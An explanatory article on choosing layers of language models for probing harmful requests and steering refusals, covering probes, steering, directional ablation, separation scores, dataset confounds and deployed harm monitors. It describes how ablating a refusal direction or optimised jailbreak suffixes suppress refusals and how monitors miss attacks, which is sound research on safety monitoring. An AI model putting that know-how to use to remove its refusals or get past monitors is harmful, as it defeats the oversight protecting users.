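# Choosing layers of a language model for safety detection and intervention

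## Layers, activations and what it means to intervene at a layer

A large language model predicts the next piece of a text by passing the text through a stack of processing stages called layers. Developers who release such a model as a chat assistant usually give it safety training, after which it declines, or refuses, many harmful requests. The model after safety training is called an aligned model, and the pre-trained model it was built from is the base model. Researchers can look for a harmful request in the numbers the model computes between input and output, and they can alter those numbers to make refusal more or less likely. Both tasks require choosing a layer. A model of modest size has 32 layers and a large one has 80, and an intervention that works at one layer may do almost nothing eight layers earlier.

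### From a prompt to the first word of a reply

Suppose a chat model with 32 layers receives two prompts, "How do I poison my neighbour's dog?" and "How do I wash my neighbour's dog?" Software splits each prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adds a chat template, a fixed set of marker tokens that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of a few thousand numbers. At this point, if "poison" and "wash" are single tokens, the two prompts differ at exactly one position.

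Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network (often called an MLP) processes each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives; each adds something to it. With h(0) for the embedding at some token position and h(l) for the vector there after layer l,

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where a(l) is the output of attention and m(l) the output of the feed-forward network, which takes h(l−1) + a(l) as its input. After 32 layers the vector is the embedding plus 64 additions. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and layers affect one another only through what they add to it. The vector at one layer and one token position is an activation.

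A token in these models cannot attend to later tokens, so the two prompts have identical activations at all 32 layers before the first word that differs. The last position matters most for the reply because its final activation determines the reply's first token. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* that the last token belongs to the template, so its embedding is the same for harmful and harmless prompts. Any difference between the prompts must reach this position through attention, and it does so in the early layers. In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers to tell malicious from normal inputs by the last position's activation, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The classifiers did little better than guessing on the embedding, but their accuracy approached 80% after one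 layer and passed 95% a few layers later.

The model converts its last layer's activation into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Refusals tend to open with stock phrases, so many experimenters judge whether a model is refusing from the first token of its reply. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, compute a refusal margin by subtracting the combined logits of openers such as "Sure" and "Here" from those of openers such as "I'm" and "Sorry". In their main model, Qwen2.5-Omni, all 300 recorded refusals began with "I'm", and none of the 180 compliant answers began with "I". Judging by the first token can still mislead. In one experiment in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a push toward refusal made nearly every reply open with refusal vocabulary, but only about a third of the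 full replies ended as refusals, and the rest went on to answer.

A layer number alone doesn't identify an activation, because every layer holds one activation per token. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at two positions in three chat models: the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the template. They looked at harmful prompts the model had accepted and harmless prompts it had refused. At the end of the instruction, the activations for accepted harmful prompts mostly lay close to those for other harmful prompts. At the end of the template, they lay close to those for other accepted prompts, though in Llama-2 this pattern appeared only in later layers. Deleting the template tokens after the instruction also lowered the refusal rate on harmful prompts, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama-3 and by 15 to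 17 points in the other two models. A probe for "harmfulness at layer 12" may therefore detect different things depending on which token's activation it reads.

### Reading and changing an activation

A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, s = w·h + b, and labels the prompt harmful when s is above zero. Researchers fit w and b to activations whose labels they know, often by logistic regression. A simpler recipe needs no fitting. The difference-in-means direction at a given layer and token position is

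d = (mean of h over harmful prompts) − (mean of h over harmless prompts)

and dividing d by its length gives a unit vector v. The product v·h then says how far an activation lies along the direction, and a threshold on it makes a probe.

The same vector v can be used to intervene. Steering adds a multiple of v to the activation h while the model runs, giving h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. Directional ablation removes the activation's component along v and leaves the rest unchanged, giving h′ = h − (v·h)v.

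As a two-dimensional example, suppose two harmful prompts give the activations (5, 5) and (3, 5), and two harmless ones give (2, 0) and (0, 2). The class means are (4, 5) and (1, 1), so their difference is d = (3, 4). Its length is 5, so the unit vector is v = (0.6, 0.8).

| Activation h | Class | Score v·h | Steered, h + 5v | Ablated, h − (v·h)v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | harmful | 7.0 | (8, 9) | (0.8, −0.6) |
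| (3, 5) | harmful | 5.8 | (6, 9) | (−0.48, 0.36) |
| (2, 0) | harmless | 1.2 | (5, 4) | (1.28, −0.96) |
| (0, 2) | harmless | 1.6 | (3, 6) | (−0.96, 0.72) |

A threshold at 3.9, halfway between the mean scores of the two classes, separates the classes perfectly. Steering with α = 5 moves the harmless activation (2, 0) to (5, 4), whose score of 6.2 is on the harmful side of the threshold. After ablation, every score is zero and both classes have the same mean, (0.16, −0.12).

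The strength of 5 in the table equals the distance between the class means. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, scale their steering vectors to this distance, so a coefficient of 1 always moves the average activation without the behaviour onto the average activation with it. Without a rule like this, comparisons between layers would be unfair, because the same α can be a large push at one layer and a slight one at another.

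Experiments also differ in how many layers they intervene on. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compute a difference-in-means vector for every layer and every template token after the instruction, and keep the one that performs best in validation. To induce refusal, they add this vector at the layer it came from, at all token positions. To suppress refusal, they ablate it at every layer and position, so the model can never represent it. Foo and Lee instead ablate one layer at a time, each with its own direction. "Ablating the layer-16 direction" can therefore mean removing it from layer 16 alone or from the whole model, and only experiments like Foo and Lee's compare layers as places to intervene.

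### Three meanings of "this layer carries safety information"

The phrase can mean that a probe can predict the harmful-or-harmless label from the layer's activations. It can also mean that changing those activations changes whether the model refuses, or that safety training put the behaviour into the layer's own weights, the parameters that determine what the layer adds to the stream. A layer may meet one of these definitions without meeting the others.

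Readability is the weakest of the three because of the update equation. Suppose layer 5 adds a vector that marks a request as harmful. The activation after layer 20 is the activation after layer 5 plus whatever layers 6 to 20 added, so it still contains that vector unless a later layer deletes it. Elhage and colleagues describe this persistence and saw hints that some components do delete information. A probe at layer 20 can therefore score very well by using the vector that layer 5 added. High accuracy at a layer is poor evidence that the layer computes anything about harm, and a jump in accuracy from one layer to the next is somewhat better evidence. Information can also move between tokens. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes how attention can recover, many layers later, something written at an earlier token, so a harm signal written at "poison" may not reach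 the last position until the middle layers.

A probe may also find information that the model doesn't use to produce its output. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the next layer responds only to the direction u = (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to v. For the harmful activation (5, 5), u·h is 1, and it stays 1 after ablation or any amount of steering along v. A probe can therefore read the label perfectly along v even though nothing downstream depends on it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that the probe may have learned something that only correlates with the label, such as word frequency.

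Foo and Lee found that a direction can distinguish harmful from benign prompts at a layer where ablating it barely affects refusal. They tested four layers of the 28-layer language model inside Qwen2.5-Omni, which takes speech as well as text. At all four, a direction fitted to harmful and benign prompts separated the two classes almost perfectly, with an AUROC (the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random benign one) of at least 0.997. Ablating the direction lowered the average refusal margin by only 0.10 at layer 8, but by 7.10 at layer 16, from 6.85 to just below zero.

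The benign prompts behind these numbers came from templates. With naturally worded ones, the effect at layer 16 shrank to −1.79, though it was still much larger than the −0.03 at layer 8. A small effect at a single layer also does not prove that the layer does nothing, because later layers may restore what the experimenter removed. When Foo and Lee ablated layers 8 to 15 together, the margin fell by 6.01, but that range includes layers with large effects of their own, so the result does not show whether this restoration happens.

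A causal effect at a layer is weak evidence about what that layer's weights do. The activation after layer 16 includes what every earlier layer wrote, so changing it may disrupt the work of layers 10 to 15. For this reason, Foo and Lee claim to have found where the refusal margin depends on the direction, not where the model computes refusal. Testing the weights requires intervening on them directly. Li and colleagues scale the weights in a range of layers up or down, or freeze them during further training, and call the range that matters most the "safety layers".

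Fine-tuning can break a model's refusals while leaving information about whether a request is harmful readable from its activations. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), three code-writing models complied with the great majority of harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmful data, but probes trained afresh on each altered model could still tell those requests from benign ones. Because the probes were new, this does not show that the original safety mechanism survived intact.

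Two studies seem to disagree about whether a model's activations distinguish malicious prompts from normal ones before safety training. Zhou and colleagues found that their classifiers did about as well on base models as on aligned ones, and concluded that models learn the distinction in pre-training. Li and colleagues compared the angle between the activations of a normal and a malicious prompt with the angle between those of two normal prompts. In aligned models, a gap between the two angles appeared in the middle layers, but the three base models they examined showed no noticeable gap at any layer. They concluded that base models cannot tell the two kinds of prompt apart. The most likely explanation is that the measures differ in sensitivity, since an angle depends on the whole vector, whereas a classifier can use a single direction that contributes very little to it. If so, safety training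 enlarges a difference that classifiers could already detect, and the missing gap is not evidence that base models cannot draw the distinction. However, the classifiers may have relied partly on style, because Zhou and colleagues took the malicious questions from public benchmarks and had other language models write the normal ones.

Each meaning matters for a different practical decision. Someone who builds a monitor to flag harmful requests needs only a layer where the label can be read, including on new kinds of input. Steering requires a layer where a change alters behaviour, which may not be the same one. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, Bajwa and Poesio detected awareness of high stakes best at layer 20 but got the strongest steering effect from layers 6 to 10. A developer who fine-tunes an aligned model for a new task and wants it to keep refusing harmful requests has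 to decide which weights to freeze. This decision is only about weights, and *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) notes that freezing weights limits how far the model can adapt.

### Layer numbers and recording points

Layer numbers do not carry over directly from one paper to another. Arditi and colleagues record the activation at the start of a layer and count from 1, which makes the embedding the activation of layer 1. Zhao and colleagues record it after the layer. Li and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues also record it afterwards, but call the first layer 0. Much code relies on the Transformers library, and Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes a list of hidden states that holds the embedding output followed by one entry per layer, so a 32-layer model yields 33 entries. The same vector, the one that leaves the twelfth block of the stack, has three different numbers:

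| Convention | Embedding | Output of the twelfth block |
|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | 1 | 13 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 0 | 12 |
| Hugging Face hidden states, indexed from 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Li and colleagues | no number | 11 |
| Zhou and colleagues | left of layer 0 | 11 |

Researchers compare layers across models of different sizes by normalised depth, which is the layer number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 12 of 32 has a normalised depth of 0.375, and layer 31 of 80 has a similar one, 0.39. An error of one layer changes normalised depth by about 0.03 in a 32-layer model. This hardly matters for a claim about "the middle layers", but it does matter when someone copies a steering layer or the first or last layer of a frozen range from a paper into code.

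Researchers can also record activations at different points within a layer. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) uses separate symbols for the stream after attention and the stream after the feed-forward network. Models also rescale the stream before a component uses it, which is called normalisation. Researchers can record the vector before or after that step. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, a probe refitted to vectors from before normalisation was as accurate as one fitted to vectors from after it, but the refitted probe's direction had half the causal effect.

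## Scoring layers by how well they separate safe from unsafe inputs

Anyone building a monitor for harmful requests has to choose which layer it reads. Researchers usually collect a set of safe prompts and a set of unsafe ones, record the activations of both at every layer, and calculate a score for how far apart the two sets are at each layer. They use several such separation scores, and different scores can rank the same two layers in opposite orders.

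### The scores and a worked example

Most scores first project each activation h onto a unit vector v, usually the difference-in-means direction at that layer, to get a single number v·h. The simplest score is the gap G, the average projection of the unsafe prompts minus that of the safe ones. G is hard to compare across layers because it scales with the activations. The residual stream is a running sum, so its vectors tend to get longer with depth, and G can grow with them even when the two classes overlap as much as before. A margin, the distance from a class to the decision threshold, has the same problem, since the average safe prompt has a margin of G/2 when the threshold is halfway between the two averages.

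Taking cosines removes the length of the activation. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, define

Sep = (mean of cos(h, v) over unsafe inputs) − (mean of cos(h, v) over safe inputs)

In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, both harmful activations have a cosine of 0.99 with v, and the harmless ones have cosines of 0.6 and 0.8, so Sep is 0.29. Doubling every activation would double G from 5 to 10 but leave Sep unchanged. The angle gap that Li and colleagues measured between pairs of prompts also does not depend on the activations' length.

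Neither G nor Sep takes account of how widely each class spreads around its average. A Fisher-type ratio does:

D = B / (B + W)

Here B is the scatter between the classes along v and W is the scatter within them. For two classes of equal size, each with standard deviation σ, B = (G/2)² and W = σ². D is 0 when the class averages are equal and approaches 1 as the scatter within each class shrinks towards 0. LayerNavigator and TopoSteer, two methods for choosing steering layers, also rank layers by the geometry of their activations.

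Probe accuracy and AUROC measure the overlap itself. Researchers normally obtain them by counting, but formulas exist for the case where the projections follow normal distributions. The projection of a random unsafe prompt minus that of a random safe one then has mean G and standard deviation σ√2. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

AUROC = Φ(G / (σ√2))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, derive this formula for probes that detect social bias, but nothing in it is specific to bias.

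Suppose that at layer A the safe and unsafe prompts have average projections of 0 and 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. At layer B the averages are 0 and 6 and the standard deviation is 4.

| Score | Formula | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between means | G | 2 | 6 |
| Average safe margin | G/2 | 1 | 3 |
| Fisher-type ratio | D = B/(B + W) | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Accuracy with the threshold halfway | Φ(G/(2σ)) | 0.84 | 0.77 |
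| AUROC | Φ(G/(σ√2)) | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Share of unsafe prompts caught at 1% false alarms | 1 − Φ(2.33 − G/σ) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

Layer B's gap is three times layer A's, but its classes overlap more, so layer A is the better place for a detector. Under these assumptions, the last four rows depend only on G/σ, which is 2 at layer A and 1.5 at layer B, so they all rank the layers in the same order. With real activations the rankings can differ, for example when a few safe prompts have very high projections. Such prompts hardly change AUROC but can ruin a detector that must keep false alarms at 1%.

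### A composite score for models that take images

D'Incà's team designed Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS) to make multimodal models, which accept images and video as well as text, refuse harmful visual requests. MARS takes a refusal direction from text prompts and adds it at one layer. Because unsafe images are hard to collect, it combines several scores to choose that layer without them.

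D'Incà and colleagues computed the direction from 100 harmful prompts in the MaliciousInstruct dataset and 100 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, leaving out prompts that the model did not refuse or accept as expected. For validation they took 100 harmful prompts per class from a different source, HarmBench, and 100 further Alpaca instructions as the safe class. Each layer then receives three scores:

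- direction consistency, the cosine between the refusal direction and a second direction computed from the validation prompts;
- separability, the share of validation prompts that lie nearer to the mean of their own class than to the other, averaged over the two classes;
- safe-text margin, b minus the average projection of the safe validation prompts, where b is the midpoint between the mean projections of accepted and refused prompts.

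They rescale each score so that the worst layer gets 0 and the best gets 1, add the three, and steer at the layer with the highest total. The next table gives the results on ViSU, a benchmark in which models caption safe and unsafe images, and on MMMU-Pro, a test of general multimodal ability.

| Model | Chosen layer | Unsafe images refused, before → after | Safe images refused, after | MMMU-Pro accuracy, before → after |
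|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 26 | 18.2% → 43.3% | 1.3% | 26.5% → 26.6% |
| Molmo2 8B | 22 | 0.2% → 68.1% | 7.3% | 34.8% → 34.8% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 25 | 11.2% → 70.4% | 10.3% | 36.5% → 36.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 23 | 14.2% → 78.5% | 2.2% | 39.3% → 39.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22 | 22.9% → 51.1% | 0.6% | 35.6% → 24.5% |

MARS raised refusals of unsafe images in all five models, though Qwen3.5 lost almost a third of its accuracy on MMMU-Pro. Much of the gain may come from parts of MARS other than the layer score, so experiments that drop one term from the score are better evidence of its value. Dropping separability cut Molmo2's refusals of unsafe images from 68.1% to 12.3% and raised InternVL's refusals of safe images from 10.3% to 32.8%. Dropping direction consistency doubled InternVL's refusals of safe images and lowered Gemma's accuracy on MMMU-Pro by seven points. Dropping the margin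 changed the results only for Molmo2, and in the two Qwen models any two of the terms picked the same layer as all three. These experiments show that separability matters, but they compare the chosen layer only with the layers that the remaining terms pick, so a better layer may exist.

The rescaling step can also turn trivial differences into large ones. If separability ranges from 0.97 to 1.00 across layers, rescaling stretches that range to 0 to 1. Misclassifying one validation prompt changes a layer's average accuracy by 0.005, which changes its rescaled score by 0.17.

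D'Incà and colleagues also report Sep, and their results show how a cosine score can mislead. On raw image activations, Sep was close to zero at most layers because both safe and unsafe images pointed strongly along the refusal direction, apparently because images in general share a large component along it. The team estimated this component by averaging the activations for randomly coloured images, then subtracted it from every activation. Sep rose in all three models they examined. However, subtracting one fixed vector shifts every projection at a layer by the same amount, so G, D and AUROC along the refusal direction cannot change. The subtraction still matters for MARS, which steers only inputs with a positive projection, because the shift changes which inputs those are.

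### Refused against answered harmful requests

A ratio like D also works on whole vectors. Xu, in *The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, a Dartmouth thesis, scores layers by a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = |μ₁ − μ₂|² / (S₁ + S₂)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean activations of two classes and S₁ and S₂ measure how far each class scatters around its mean. Both classes here consist of replies to harmful requests, which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct either refused or answered. To obtain answers, Xu appended to each of 800 harmful prompts a suffix optimised to make the model open with a word such as "Sure". The model still refused nearly all of them. Only 47 replies counted as harmful compliance, 33 in the training data and 14 in the test data. Each reply's activation at a layer is the average over its first eight tokens.

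The signal-to-noise ratio between answered and refused requests peaked at layer 9 of 16, at 0.275. But two control comparisons also peaked at layer 9: harmful answers against replies to benign prompts (0.253) and refusals against replies to benign prompts (0.568). This model's replies therefore differ most at layer 9 in general, and the peak is not evidence that the layer is linked to the choice between refusing and complying. The model has also already written "I can't" or "Sure" by the eighth token, so the activations may differ simply because the words do.

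A detector at layer 9 compared each reply's distance to the nearest refused and nearest answered training examples. It reached an AUROC of 0.960 and an accuracy of 88.3%. Labelling every reply a refusal would have been 94.2% accurate, because 226 of the 240 test replies were refusals. The reported accuracy and F1 score imply that the detector caught 13 of the 14 harmful answers and raised 27 false alarms. Steering at layer 9 with the difference between the class means stopped 11 of the 14 harmful answers and left 50 benign replies intact. Xu steered only at layer 9, so this pilot cannot show that the layer with the highest SNR is the best one to steer.

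### Scores near the ceiling

With easy prompts, AUROC is close to 1 at many layers, so it is no longer useful for ranking them. The formula above gives an AUROC of 0.998 when G/σ is 4 and within 10⁻⁸ of 1 when G/σ is 8. Hai and Li measured separations between about 8 and 40 on sentence pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", and their probes scored about 1.0 throughout. Scores were also close to 1 at Foo and Lee's four layers, although ablation had a far larger effect at layer 16 than at layer 8.

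When several layers have AUROCs near 1, their ranking depends mostly on sampling noise. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) chose layers by AUROC on 50 harmful and 50 benign prompts. With that many prompts, an AUROC of 0.99 has a standard error of about 0.01, using a standard approximation. The standard error of the difference between two layers is somewhat smaller because both are scored on the same prompts, but layers that score 0.98 and 0.99 could easily swap places on another 100 prompts. Reporting the best layer's score on the prompts used to select it would also inflate the result. Llorente-Saguer avoided this by evaluating on separate data.

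Layers' scores differ more on harder data, but they also depend on the dataset. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026), the last of Gemma-3-4B's 34 layers was the best at detecting posts about self-harm on both datasets. Its AUROC was 0.969 on one dataset and 0.817 on the other, where the probe often missed posts that used figurative language or mentioned self-harm in a news or legal context. On this harder dataset, the score had a standard deviation of 0.05 across cross-validation folds, probably more than the difference between neighbouring layers.

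Another remedy is to measure detection at a low false-alarm rate, which a deployed monitor needs. Llorente-Saguer compared three ways of fitting a harm direction in 12 small models. Their average AUROCs were 0.982, 0.975 and 0.962, but at a 1% false-alarm rate they detected 80%, 71% and 61% of harmful prompts. Transferring a direction from the base version of Gemma 3 to the aligned version lowered AUROC by only 0.057, to 0.922, but the share detected at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 75% to 17.5%. Ranking layers by AUROC could hide differences this large.

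Fixing the false-alarm rate also makes it possible to compare a monitor with the model's own refusals. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) sets each monitor's false-alarm rate to the rate at which the model refuses harmless prompts. A linear probe had an AUROC of 0.809 and caught 31.5% of harmful prompts. Latent Guard, a detector that compares activations with class means, had an AUROC of 0.65 and caught 24.1%. The models' own refusals caught 32.1%, so neither monitor did better than the refusals on this measure.

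### Differences that have nothing to do with safety

A layer can score highly because the two sets of prompts differ in something other than safety. Harmful and harmless prompts often come from different benchmarks, which can also differ in punctuation or formatting. Llorente-Saguer noticed that prompts in AdvBench, a common harmful set, all end with a full stop, whereas Alpaca instructions typically don't. A classifier using only the last character would separate the two almost perfectly, so the study strips final punctuation from every prompt. In Xu's data, only the harmful prompts have an optimised suffix, so comparing refusals with benign replies also compares prompts with and without a suffix.

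In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested how much probes rely on such cues. Their probes, which read the last token at the last layer, exceeded 98% accuracy on prompts from the datasets they were trained on. A naive Bayes classifier that only counted words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. The team then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each malicious prompt while keeping its grammar and length, so that a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca correctly labelled only 20.6% of these rewrites as harmless. Accuracy recovered to 96% when GPT-4o rephrased the rewrites to remove the style of the original prompts, which shows that the probe had learned the style of AdvBench prompts.

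The activations may still contain information about harm. The probe's training data included no rewritten prompts, so nothing in training discouraged it from relying on style, and a probe trained on matched pairs might have found a different direction. Llorente-Saguer offers some evidence that activations do contain this information. Directions fitted to AdvBench and Alpaca prompts without final punctuation still averaged an AUROC of 0.982 on an evaluation set that included two new harmful benchmarks and harmless prompts with alarming wording. However, that score pools the alarming prompts with ordinary Alpaca instructions, so it could be high even if the directions separated the alarming ones poorly from harmful prompts.

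Matched prompts control for topic, wording and length together. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) applies this control to prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads while doing a task. Each real attack has a matched "clean twin", and the probe must score the attack higher. The study chose a middle layer in advance and then checked how other layers would have performed. In applications absent from the training data, the middle layer was the best for three of six models. Its AUROC was 0.04 below the best layer's in two Nemotron models and 0.08 below in Qwen3.5, whose best layers came early. Matching prompts this closely makes differences between layers visible again, though they were modest here.

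Harmless prompts with alarming words test whether a score depends on vocabulary. XSTest collects such prompts, including questions about how to kill a Python process. Wang and colleagues' probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test at every layer of three models. The classifiers separated malicious prompts from Alpaca instructions well at many layers, but classified harmless prompts that tend to trigger refusals much like malicious ones. Vocabulary may not be the only reason, because models refuse such prompts by mistake and the classifiers may be correctly detecting that error.

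Shuffling the labels guards against a different failure, overfitting. An activation has thousands of dimensions, and a linear probe with more dimensions than training prompts can usually fit any labels perfectly, even random ones. If researchers shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure, the score on held-out prompts should fall to chance. Hai and Li give the standard deviation of a chance AUROC as √((n₁ + n₂ + 1)/(12·n₁·n₂)) for n₁ and n₂ test examples, which is 0.058 for two classes of 50, so a single layer can reach 0.6 by luck. For Xu's SNR, shuffling should give roughly 0.016 with 33 and 526 training replies, if S is the average squared distance from the class mean. This is far below the observed 0.275. But shuffling breaks the link between the labels and the full stops as well as the link between the labels and harm, so a probe that relies on punctuation passes this control.

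### Harmful against harmless, or refused against answered

The layer that best separates harmful from harmless prompts may reflect the response the model has settled on rather than the prompts' harmfulness. Aligned models refuse most harmful prompts and answer most harmless ones, so the two sets usually differ in both harmfulness and response. Arditi and colleagues' method contrasts these sets at the template tokens, and MARS makes the two differences coincide completely by keeping only harmful prompts that were refused and harmless ones that were accepted.

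The token position affects which of the two contrasts dominates. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors* moved Latent Guard's comparison of class means from the end of the instruction to the end of the template, and found that the difference between refused and answered prompts dominates the class means there, regardless of which prompts are used to compute them. Llorente-Saguer computed one direction from activations at the last template token and another from each dimension's maximum across the words of the prompt. The two directions were about 73 degrees apart at the same layer of the same models. Each separated harmful from benign prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.91 when applied to the activations used to compute the other, so a high AUROC is not enough to distinguish them.

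The control is to compare all four combinations of the two labels: harmful prompts that the model refuses, harmful prompts it answers, harmless prompts it refuses and harmless prompts it answers. Zhao and colleagues used the second and third groups to separate harmfulness from refusal. Finding enough examples is difficult, and Xu had just 47 harmful answers. Altered models offer a way around this shortage. Llorente-Saguer tested "abliterated" models, whose refusal direction had been removed from the weights, and found harm detection within 0.003 AUROC of the ordinary aligned versions. At those layers and positions, the score evidently did not depend on the model's ability to refuse.

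### Monitors that read several layers

A monitor need not commit to one layer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system at Anthropic that watches for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At each token, its linear probe joins the activations of all layers end to end into one long vector. The score is then a sum with a separate weight vector for every layer,

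s = w₁·h(1) + w₂·h(2) + … + w_L·h(L) + b

and training sets all the weights together. Running the probe is cheap because the model has already computed the activations. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, it takes about 377,000 operations per token, against roughly 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

The team tested the probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the model's safeguards, and set the threshold so that the probe flagged 0.1% of ordinary conversations. When the probe used all layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded, and every version with fewer layers did worse. This suggests that layers carry complementary information, although a probe with more layers also has more weights to fit. In trials on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier,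 and the combined system flagged 0.05%.

By contrast, Google DeepMind's deployed probes for Gemini read one fixed layer from the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how the probe combines tokens. A linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 99% of attacks buried in very long prompts. A probe that took the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens missed 3%, although both had trained only on short prompts. The second probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests and 6.7% of legitimate security questions that resembled attacks, so alarming wording is still a problem in production.

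The two systems cover different dangers in different models, and their error rates aren't comparable. But the Gemini results show that changing how a probe combines tokens can make a very large difference even when the layer stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues also smooth the score over neighbouring tokens, and their probe missed more attacks without this smoothing.

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) keeps information from every layer more compactly by reducing each layer to one number, the cosine between the last token's activation and that layer's harm direction. It treats the sequence of cosines across layers as a trajectory. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the cosine for harmful prompts was near zero in roughly the first eight layers, rose steadily through the middle layers and ended above about 0.4. For benign prompts, it stayed flat or fluctuated around zero. As with Li and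 colleagues' angles, the near-zero cosines don't imply that early layers lack information about harmfulness, since Zhou and colleagues' classifiers already did well there.

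## Scoring layers by changing them and watching the output

Effect scores measure how much a layer influences the model's reply, which separation scores do not show. Researchers change the activations at one candidate layer at a time, let the model continue, and record how much its tendency to refuse shifts. Removing a direction on harmful prompts tests whether refusal depends on it (necessity). Adding the direction on harmless prompts tests whether it is enough to produce a refusal (sufficiency).

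### The selection rule of 2024

Arditi and colleagues combined both tests into a rule that much later work copies or uses as a baseline. They used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts to compute one candidate vector for each combination of layer and template token after the instruction. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, which gives 160 candidates. They scored the candidates on another 32 prompts of each class.

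Generating full replies for every candidate would be slow, so the team reads only the probabilities for the first token of the reply. They add up the probabilities of the tokens that usually open a refusal in that model, such as "I" in Llama-3, and convert the total P to log-odds:

refusal metric = log(P / (1 − P))

The metric is 0 when P is one half, about 4.6 when P is 0.99 and about −4.6 when P is 0.01. Each candidate then receives three scores:

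- the bypass score, the average refusal metric on harmful prompts while the direction is ablated throughout the model;
- the induce score, the average refusal metric on harmless prompts when the vector is added at its own layer;
- the KL score, which measures how far ablation changes the first-token probabilities on harmless prompts.

The rule selects the candidate with the lowest bypass score, provided that its induce score is above 0, its KL score is below 0.1 and it does not come from the last fifth of the layers.

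The condition on the induce score excludes directions that refusal depends on but that cannot produce a refusal by themselves. The KL condition guards against general damage, since a model that outputs nonsense also stops refusing. KL divergence compares two probability distributions p and q over the next token t:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(t) · log(p(t) / q(t))

The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical. Suppose a model opens its reply to a harmless prompt with "Sure" 90% of the time and "Here" 10% of the time. If ablation changed these figures to 75% and 25%, the divergence would be 0.07 and the candidate would pass. At 70% and 30%, the divergence would be 0.12 and the candidate would fail. The check covers only the first token, so it can miss damage that appears later in the reply.

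Excluding late layers addresses a weakness of the refusal metric. Close to the output, some directions correspond to particular tokens, and removing the one for "I" would lower the metric just by stopping the model from writing "I". *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) offers some evidence that late layers carry the wording of refusals. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, ablating a group of features tied to content-safety language had almost no effect on responses to harmful prompts at layer 9. At layer 31 it had a clear effect on them, but it also affected responses to self-referential prompts, which a separate group of features had mostly controlled at earlier layers. Although the confidence intervals are wide, this suggests that the cut-off may not remove every layer that mainly controls wording, because layer 31 of 42 is within the first 80% of the stack.

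The table gives the choices for all 13 models. Arditi and colleagues count layers from 0 in the table, unlike in their equations, so layer 12 in the table means the output of the twelfth block.

| Model | Chosen layer / total | Normalised depth | Induce score | KL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | 15/24 | 0.63 | 1.64 | 0.077 |
| Qwen 7B | 17/32 | 0.53 | 1.11 | 0.069 |
| Qwen 14B | 23/40 | 0.58 | 1.61 | 0.014 |
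| Qwen 72B | 62/80 | 0.78 | 1.89 | 0.034 |
| Yi 6B | 20/32 | 0.63 | 1.97 | 0.046 |
| Yi 34B | 37/60 | 0.62 | 1.87 | 0.069 |
| Gemma 2B | 10/18 | 0.56 | 6.71 | 0.067 |
| Gemma 7B | 14/28 | 0.50 | 6.85 | 0.091 |
| Llama-2 7B | 14/32 | 0.44 | 5.94 | 0.073 |
| Llama-2 13B | 26/40 | 0.65 | 2.79 | 0.092 |
| Llama-2 70B | 21/80 | 0.26 | 5.19 | 0.036 |
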